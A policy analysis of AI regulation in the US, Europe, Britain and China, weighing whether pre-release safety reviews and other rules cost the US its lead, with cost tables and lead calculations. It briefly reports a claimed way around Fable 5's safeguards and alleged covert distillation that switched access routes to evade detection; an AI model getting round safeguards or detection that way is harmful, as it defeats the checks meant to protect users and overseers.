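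The US tightened its limits on chip sales to China in 2025, then loosened them. In April the administration began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. It relented in July, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. Less than a year after R1, the US government was willing to license better chips for China than it had allowed when R1 came out. The reasons included trade talks and a different version of the race argument. Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both argued that Chinese developers would remain dependent on American chips if they could buy them.

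Congress was more hawkish, though not consistently. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025), the defence bill that negotiators agreed in December 2025 authorised the administration to bar American investment in Chinese AI. But the negotiators left out a provision, which Nvidia had strongly opposed, that would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

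R1 seems to have had little effect on the direction of US AI rules. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and commissioned what became the AI Action Plan before the fall in Nvidia's shares made R1 famous. R1 gave supporters of looser rules a memorable example, but the White House already agreed with them.

### Controls on American models before K3

By June 2026 the administration was more worried about what American models could do. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

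Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It did say that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

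The government relaxed the controls in two steps. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 in a letter of 26 June. DW reported that the department withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. Fable 5 returned the next day.

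The Commerce Department justified both steps by citing its assessment of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology will reach people who should not have it. Fear that China and Russia might use the models as weapons was part of the reason for the controls, which took two of the best American models off the market more than a month before K3.

Critics cited the same rivals to argue against such controls. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that moves like these could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors win.

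Keeping an American model from China matters most if China has nothing as good, so an official who wrongly thinks Chinese labs already have an equal model should see less point in the control. Overestimating what Chinese hackers could do with the American model would make the control seem more important.

### K3 and the rules at home

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* describes Sacks' response to K3, posted the day after Moonshot announced it. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race." Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

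K3 had done well in the rankings Sacks cited, although it was months behind on broader tests. But it was weak evidence that rules had made America lose its lead. Anthropic's proposal was not law, and the review Trump had ordered in June had not begun. The government had kept Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks and limited the first release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions could hardly explain how Moonshot had built a model that must have taken months to train. At most, K3 supported a warning about future rules by suggesting that the United States had less time to spare.

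Other people blamed K3 on other American policies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate. K3's release cannot establish which of these policies is at fault, and people mostly took it as support for what they already believed.

The administration kept pre-release review after K3. On 4 August, 19 days after Moonshot's announcement, it presented a voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies there agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework carried out the order Trump had signed on 2 June and kept its 30-day review period. Trump had cancelled an earlier version of the order in May.

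The administration has not published the framework, so its contents are known only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, where only a limited number of employees may use it and detailed records are kept of who does. Officials from several parts of the government take part, and they asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

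The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so it has almost no effect on them. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". Because the scheme is voluntary, a Chinese lab has no reason to seek the US government's approval, whether its model is open or closed.

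Excluding open models could nevertheless help Chinese labs. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out how much the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap, and said the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American labs dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought Chinese companies might get an unintended boost. The size of that boost depends on whether American companies wait the full 30 days, and they can avoid the wait by not taking part.

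K3 may have encouraged officials to leave open models alone, since they wanted American companies to offer alternatives to it. If so, they made a real concession to the race argument. But Sacks had objected to federal approval of models in general, and the government still reviewed the closed models that make up most of America's frontier models.

### Restrictions on Chinese labs

K3 revived the proposals that officials had rejected in 2025. By then, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed restrictions, had left, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence. More American companies were also adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap.

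Sacks opposed this response as well. On 19 July he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months those labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. The labs would gain customers from a ban. Sacks's position was consistent with opposing regulation, but fear of China alone does not explain his views, since someone who only wanted to hold China back would have welcomed the restrictions.

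Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the most serious accusations against Moonshot on 22 July. He said it had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, although the United States bars their sale to Chinese companies. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports both accusations, along with Huang's view that the right response was to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Huang was also defending his customers, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

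*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not disclosed its training chips when it released K3's weights on 27 July. The company did not respond to requests for comment. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

The dates limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, disabled it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so the public had it for less than four weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, and distilled older American models for longer. But Moonshot had probably done most of the basic training of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, before it could use Fable.

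Officials distinguished this kind of copying from ordinary distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Kratsios said that legitimate distillation was vital to open AI development, while Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying. The distinction gave the administration a reason to punish Moonshot without restricting open models in general.

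The campaign against distillation began before Kimi K3. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require the government to identify foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The White House published a memo on distillation the next day. A Chinese spokesman called the accusations groundless. In July, Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supported the bill but recommended that Congress change it first. One reason was that the bill's definition of extraction relied too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which could let a company turn a private contract into grounds for national sanctions.

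Restricting the use of Chinese models is harder than restricting their developers. Anyone could download K3 after 27 July, and an American ban cannot remove those copies. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Many technology companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, and most of them had a business interest in such models.

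Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* drew a different conclusion from the same release. It proposed testing all models, American and Chinese, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and admitting only those that passed to the American market. Under this proposal, a stronger Chinese rival would be a reason for stricter rules at home. The rule would also address the complaint that safety tests burden only American developers, at least for sales in the United States, but criminals could still download models that failed.

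On 19 October the US government published an order telling 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' software built on its models. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the underlying order dated from late July, soon after K3. But the order targeted DeepSeek rather than Moonshot, and ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) gives possible transfers of federal data to China as the reason. The practical effect was probably small, since no public record showed that any of the agencies had been using DeepSeek, and private companies remained free to use its models.

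A US rule on chip exports took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need a licence to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The week the rule took effect, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

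The accusation about Thailand makes K3 a plausible cause of the chip rule, but not the only one. Officials had been examining Chinese companies' access to chips abroad for months before K3. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked the rule to closer scrutiny after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", the same aim Sacks had used to argue for fewer rules.

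| Measure | Before K3 | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Review of closed American models | Trump ordered it on 2 June | Voluntary framework presented on 4 August |
| Punishing distillation | White House memo and committee vote in April | Bessent threatened sanctions in July |
| Entity List | Panel approved listing DeepSeek in 2025, then a delay | Bessent threatened new listings in July |
| DeepSeek in government | Device bans from January 2025 | Ban across civilian agencies, published in October |
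| Chinese access to chips abroad | Officials were examining loopholes | Licence rule in force since 19 November |

Work on all these measures had begun before K3's release. The release probably made some of them more urgent, but it led to no new policy. Its clearest effect was on Chinese labs, while American developers of closed models faced about the same review that Trump had planned in June.

### Europe's fear of falling behind

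European governments saw R1 on the same day as Washington but had no new president taking office at home, and their first response was similar to Washington's. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 because it was not satisfied with the company's answers about personal data. European officials were at least as worried about falling behind the United States as about China. R1 also gave them some hope that a lab with less money could come close to the leading American labs.

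Europe's fear of rival AI predates R1. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on competitiveness for the European Commission, the EU's executive. He urged Europe to concentrate on "closing the innovation gap with the US and China". He was not overestimating Europe's rivals, at least in AI models. He noted that about 70 percent of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) since 2017 had come from the United States, and that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European.

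Draghi was less clearly right about how much regulation contributed to the problem. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and warned that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, could overlap with data protection rules and hold back European developers. But he also blamed scarce capital, expensive energy and a divided market, and estimated that Europe needed €750 to €800 billion of extra investment a year. Changing the AI Act would bring in very little of that. In September 2025 he went further and called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

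The AI Liability Directive was the first major AI proposal withdrawn after R1. The European Commission had proposed it in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, saying it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris the same day, so critics suspected American pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied this and said the EU wanted to be more competitive.

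The official reason was credible, because national governments had made little progress on the directive in more than two years, and the EU had just updated its product liability law to cover software, which weakened the case for a separate one. Concern about competitiveness was probably part of why the Commission gave up instead of trying again. R1 had come out only three weeks earlier, too recently to have been the main cause.

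The Digital Omnibus was a larger change. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission's other reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies use these standards to turn a general duty, such as keeping an AI system accurate and secure, into specific tests. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline by a wide margin. Without the standards, a company trying to comply would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and a wrong guess would have hurt small companies most.

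The details of the delay fit this explanation well. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it wanted the duties to begin some months after the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. It did not propose postponing the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and matter more to a race to build the most advanced models. Officials who mainly feared losing that race would have had more reason to postpone those duties.

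But late standards cannot explain why the Commission also proposed giving somewhat larger companies some of the relief that the Act reserved for small ones. In July 2025, dozens of chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause, citing Europe's competitiveness. The Commission refused, although R1 was already six months old and the standards were already late. By November it had changed its position, after further delays to the standards, Draghi's speech, and months of pressure from industry and Washington.

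Fear of falling behind seems to have made the EU more willing to delay its rules, while the missing standards largely determined which rules it delayed. R1 had no clear effect of its own, and K3 came too late to influence the delay. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, 11 days after Moonshot announced K3.

Britain delayed a law that would have applied directly to frontier models. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, and it hoped to publish a bill by the end of that year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June they postponed it again, saying they wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover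 copyright. Since the reported motives were mostly about staying on good terms with American companies and the American government, a lower estimate of China's capability would probably not have led ministers to publish the bill sooner.

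## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

British ministers feared that regulation would drive AI companies away, and Trump feared that it would cost the United States its lead over China. Either fear can be mistaken even when the estimate of the rival's capability is correct, because a rule may barely slow anyone down. China's rules may also slow its labs, and those labs may depend so heavily on American models that they would slow down whenever American labs did.

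### Money and staff time

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under discussion in Brussels for general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their models, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. The costs below are in millions of euros per model.

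| Training compute (operations) | Total investment | Internal testing | Outside testing | Documentation and quality | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 61 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.34% |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 457 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | 1,993 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to make them look cheap. Its estimate of compliance costs assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation, which both raise the figure. But it also counted the full price of the chips in each model's cost, although labs can reuse chips for later models, and this makes compliance a smaller share of the total. Excluding hardware, GPT-4 cost about €43 million in staff and electricity, and compliance would have added about 2.4 percent.

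The time could matter more than the money. The Future Society assumed that five people would spend three months testing the smallest of these models and more than five months testing the largest. If a lab had to do all the testing between the end of training and release, five months would use up most of a seven-month lead. A lab could avoid much of this delay by hiring more testers or starting earlier.

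*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher share, with one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. It also cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system, which is about 17 percent of the cost of a €2.4 million system but only 0.02 percent of the cost of a €2 billion one. Such rules could hurt a small company that makes hiring software, but a country's lead in frontier models doesn't depend on such companies.

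Reporting duties also seem to require little work from frontier developers. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies with the largest models or computing clusters, and estimated that these would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each, about two months of one employee's time. But the department expected at most 15 companies to report, and if only five did, each would spend 1,000 hours.

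Trade groups said the department's figure was far too low, and an executive at a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Rinehart also asked three AI models for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Nobody has good data on these costs, and government auditors have found some official paperwork estimates far too high and others far too low. Still, $815,500 is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large.

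Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Broader laws cost far more in total. California's privacy rules on automated decisions could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, and the state's economists expected the rules to cost about $835 million in the first year. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* quotes a state analysis estimating that another bill on automated decisions might cost California agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. These costs are serious objections to the broader laws, but they are not evidence that frontier safety rules would make America lose its lead.

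The cost of audits is harder to estimate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders assess a developer's systems and practices against standards and verify its safety claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". This takes much more work than a single outside evaluation, so The Future Society's figure of €410,000 for the largest models is probably too low. However, an annual audit like the one Illinois will require need not delay any particular release, and its main burden may be the time senior researchers spend answering the auditors' questions.

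### Reviews of 30 and 90 days

Suppose an American lab is seven months ahead of its Chinese rival, about the average Epoch AI has measured, and both advance at the same speed. The table shows how many months of lead remain after a government review. The research lead is the gap in what the labs have built, and the public lead is the gap in what they have released.

| Effect of the review | Research lead, 30 days | Public lead, 30 days | Research lead, 90 days | Public lead, 90 days |
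|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays only public release | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Also stops research, after one model | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Also stops research, after two models | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlaps with six weeks of the lab's own testing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.4 |

If a safety review delays only a model's release while research continues, every model comes out late by the same amount and the loss doesn't grow. If research stops during the review, each review adds to the time the lab has lost. A lab that stopped research for two models a year would keep its lead for three and a half years under 30-day reviews and 14 months under 90-day reviews.

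Most of a lab's staff can work on the next model while officials test the last one, so no lab would stop all its research. If reviews held up a quarter of the research, two 90-day reviews a year would delay a lab by a month and a half each year, and the lead would last more than four and a half years.

Overlap between a review and a company's internal use of a model makes the most difference when the review is short. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A 30-day review would fit inside that period, while a 90-day review would run almost seven weeks past it.

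The voluntary framework that the White House presented in August 2026 probably falls between these cases. Its limit on employees' access during the review could slow a lab that relies on its newest model for research, and officials' preference for nearly finished models leaves less time for testing to overlap with development. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that developers have agreements with CAISI for pre-release evaluations, so testers may be able to start some work early.

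According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials will use a classified test of cyber capabilities to set the threshold for review, so not every model would have to wait.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a real example, although it came before the framework. The US government asked OpenAI to restrict the model before its launch, the first such request to an American company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June and to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. Axios reported that CAISI tested the model between those dates while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

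The 13-day delay equals about 6 percent of a seven-month lead, and it affected only public access. OpenAI also benefited from it, since Altman said the company made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Customers bear much of the burden of such a delay. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a review could postpone access to new capabilities for companies that depend on frontier models.

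### What China requires of its own developers

Some opponents of American rules have assumed that Chinese developers face none. In an interview before ChatGPT came out, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* sets this remark beside Xi Jinping's overhaul of the technology industry in 2021, which cost Chinese companies a total of $1 trillion in market value. Beijing also began regulating AI seriously that year. Its main binding rules are these:

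| In force since | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File details with the regulator and assess security |
| January 2023 | Deepfakes | Label misleading synthetic media and verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI for the public | Register and test models before release |
| September 2025 | Labelling | Add visible labels and hidden markers to AI-generated content |

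China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, enforces most of these rules. Sheehan explains that a company with a generative AI model asks it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subverting state power to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". The company must screen its training data in a similar way. At first, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up generative AI for industrial uses. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and in a 2025 campaign it took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

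Beijing has softened its rules when it wanted to catch up. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the regulator published a draft that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, published in July, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research they did not offer to the public. The government also put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025. Carnegie, in work that Sheehan cites, says Chinese policy swings between control and growth, depending partly on how advanced China thinks its technology is.

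This does not mean China is steadily deregulating. Sheehan reports that over the past two years the government has turned its attention to psychological harm and job losses as well as labelling. He also thinks the rules have become easier to live with for practical reasons. The government issues narrow rules quickly, revises them, and leaves many details to technical standards that companies help to write. Officials understood little about algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but they have learned a lot from years of reviewing test results.

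Chinese labs narrowed the gap under these rules. The gap peaked at 14 months in spring 2024, about nine months after the rule on generative AI took effect, and most broad estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months. This is good evidence against the claim that a country that requires testing before release cannot compete in AI.

China's progress under its AI rules is weak evidence that such rules do not slow AI development. Sheehan does not credit the rules with that progress, which he attributes partly to researchers, capital and computing power, and China might have moved faster without them. The testing rules also mostly concern content and apply when a company offers a service to the public, so a lab can train a stronger model and use it internally first. In this respect, they resemble an American review that delays only public release. China's experience therefore provides little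 evidence about the effects of limiting research, or about how a leading country would cope with rules when it has no one ahead to copy.

### Whether China would slow down too

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports a comparison of the United States to a speedboat pulling China on water skis. If the boat slows down, so does the skier. On this view, American restraint would shrink the country's lead only slightly, because Chinese labs make progress by learning from American ones.

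There is good evidence that Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on the answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. China called the claim groundless. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. V3 could have picked this up from the many ChatGPT answers posted online, but it also fits the agencies' account.

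Labs can also learn from a model without access to its answers. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

But Chinese labs also develop their own methods. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that they had greatly reduced the computation needed for "attention", the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others. He thinks scarce computing power forced them to find a more efficient method. Slower American releases would not take that method away. Epoch AI says distillation probably cannot replace the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need. American companies also copy Chinese ones. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms"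 to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

A simple calculation shows how much the dependence matters. Let *d* be the share of China's progress that depends on American progress, and suppose that both countries start at the same speed. A rule that slows American labs by a fraction *s* then slows Chinese labs by *ds*, so after *t* months a lead of *g* months becomes

*g* − *s*(1 − *d*)*t*.

A rule that slows American labs by 10 percent would erase a seven-month lead in 70 months if Chinese labs are fully independent, and in 140 months if half their progress depends on American labs. The lead would last forever only if all their progress depended on American labs. Slowing down never widens the lead in this calculation. Chinese labs would also depend less on American labs as they got closer, because they would have less left to learn from them.

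Better security can slow Chinese labs without slowing American ones. Epoch AI suggests that labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. This would reduce their sales, and it would not stop rivals from learning that a new approach works. A review before release also slows rivals a little. If it delays public access to a model by 30 days, distillers who rely on that access also start 30 days later, so American labs may recover part of the public lead they lose to the review.

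### When a short delay costs more

The case against even short delays is stronger if AI speeds up AI research. A lab with better models could then improve them faster than its rivals, even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought AI's effect on the pace of research was perhaps noticeable but not yet transformative, and expected it to grow within a few years.

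Suppose research doubles in speed once a lab's models reach a certain level, and an American lab reaches it seven months before a Chinese one. In those seven months, the American lab makes 14 months' worth of progress at the old speed. If a rule had delayed the lab's research by one month, it would make only 12 months' worth, and with a three-month delay, only eight. With a tenfold speed-up, the figures are 70, 60 and 40 months. Opponents of delay are therefore right that a one-month delay can lose a lab much more than a month's progress at the old speed.

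However, the lead grows as well, and a one-month delay always takes a seventh of it. If the Chinese lab speeds up by the same amount when it reaches the same level, the American lab never loses more than one calendar month to the delay. The Chinese lab would probably speed up less, since *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* cites an estimate that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. The danger also grows, because if research runs ten times as fast, skipping a month of tests means that nobody outside the lab has checked ten months' worth of progress.

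The compounding argument is strongest against rules that stop a lab from using its own models for research. A review that delays only public release does not interrupt that research, so the August framework's limit on employees' access may matter more than its 30-day period.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would give anyone a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and think hardware and electricity will become bottlenecks. They also argue that a lead would become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rival, which few advocates of racing openly propose. They overstate how fast China is adding electricity. The generating capacity China added in 2024 equaled about a third of the American grid's total, not more than all of it as they write, though it was still several times what the United States added that year. Their doubts about self-improvement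 are reasonable, but AI has improved a great deal since they wrote in May, and a government should plan for the possibility that they are wrong.

### Conflicting state laws

Some people also use the race argument to object to the number of rules. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". In August 2026, Adam Thierer counted 1,800 state bills, many of them relevant to frontier models, and called the situation "the worst of all worlds" (R Street Institute, *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI*, 2026).

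Most state bills never become law, and by the end of 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed major laws on frontier safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York is stricter than California on several points. New York sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, requires developers to register, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company can obey both laws by following the stricter rule on each point. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules commonly require incident reporting but differ on which developers and models they cover.

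Separate state laws could still become a problem. New York's regulators can write further rules under the RAISE Act, and other states may require different tests. If all 50 states imposed rules as expensive as those The Future Society studied, and work done to comply in one state never counted in another, compliance would cost about €71 million for a €2 billion model, or 3.5 percent. Delays would be worse if each state required its own review before release, but none of the three laws does. Thierer also complained that Congress had provided no statutory guidance. A single federal law with real safety duties would address both that complaint and the one about conflicting state laws.

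### Rules that outlast their reasons

David Sacks's fear that a voluntary review would become compulsory looks better founded after the dispute over GPT-5.6's release. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but within weeks Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval, according to Techopedia. A White House official said afterwards that "no such permission is required or granted". *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said the promised voluntary process did not exist yet.

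Reviews can also get longer. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, quotes the software executive Aaron Levie: "The risk is a year from now the review process is actually 6 months". It also quotes a reply that a week's delay here or there is "really not the end of the world". The two views are compatible. In the example above, a six-month review would leave a public lead of one month even if research continued. China's experience suggests that reviews can become faster as officials learn, but its regulators had years of practice and could change their rules easily.

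Having no law does not prevent delays either. The government took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days after customers had started using it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and criticised the lack of an agreed threshold for danger. Thierer, who wants far less regulation, made much the same complaint about "ad hoc governance". According to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use to get the model back on the market. A company cannot plan for conditions like these.

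A law could limit a review to 30 days, let the company release its model if officials miss the deadline, and expire unless Congress renews it. Congress might extend it anyway, as it has with the liability limit for nuclear accidents. But a ten-year block on state AI laws would also be hard to undo, as would the damage from a serious accident. Navigating AI Risks cites the 2011 Fukushima disaster, after which public anger hurt Japan's nuclear industry more than stricter safety rules probably would have.
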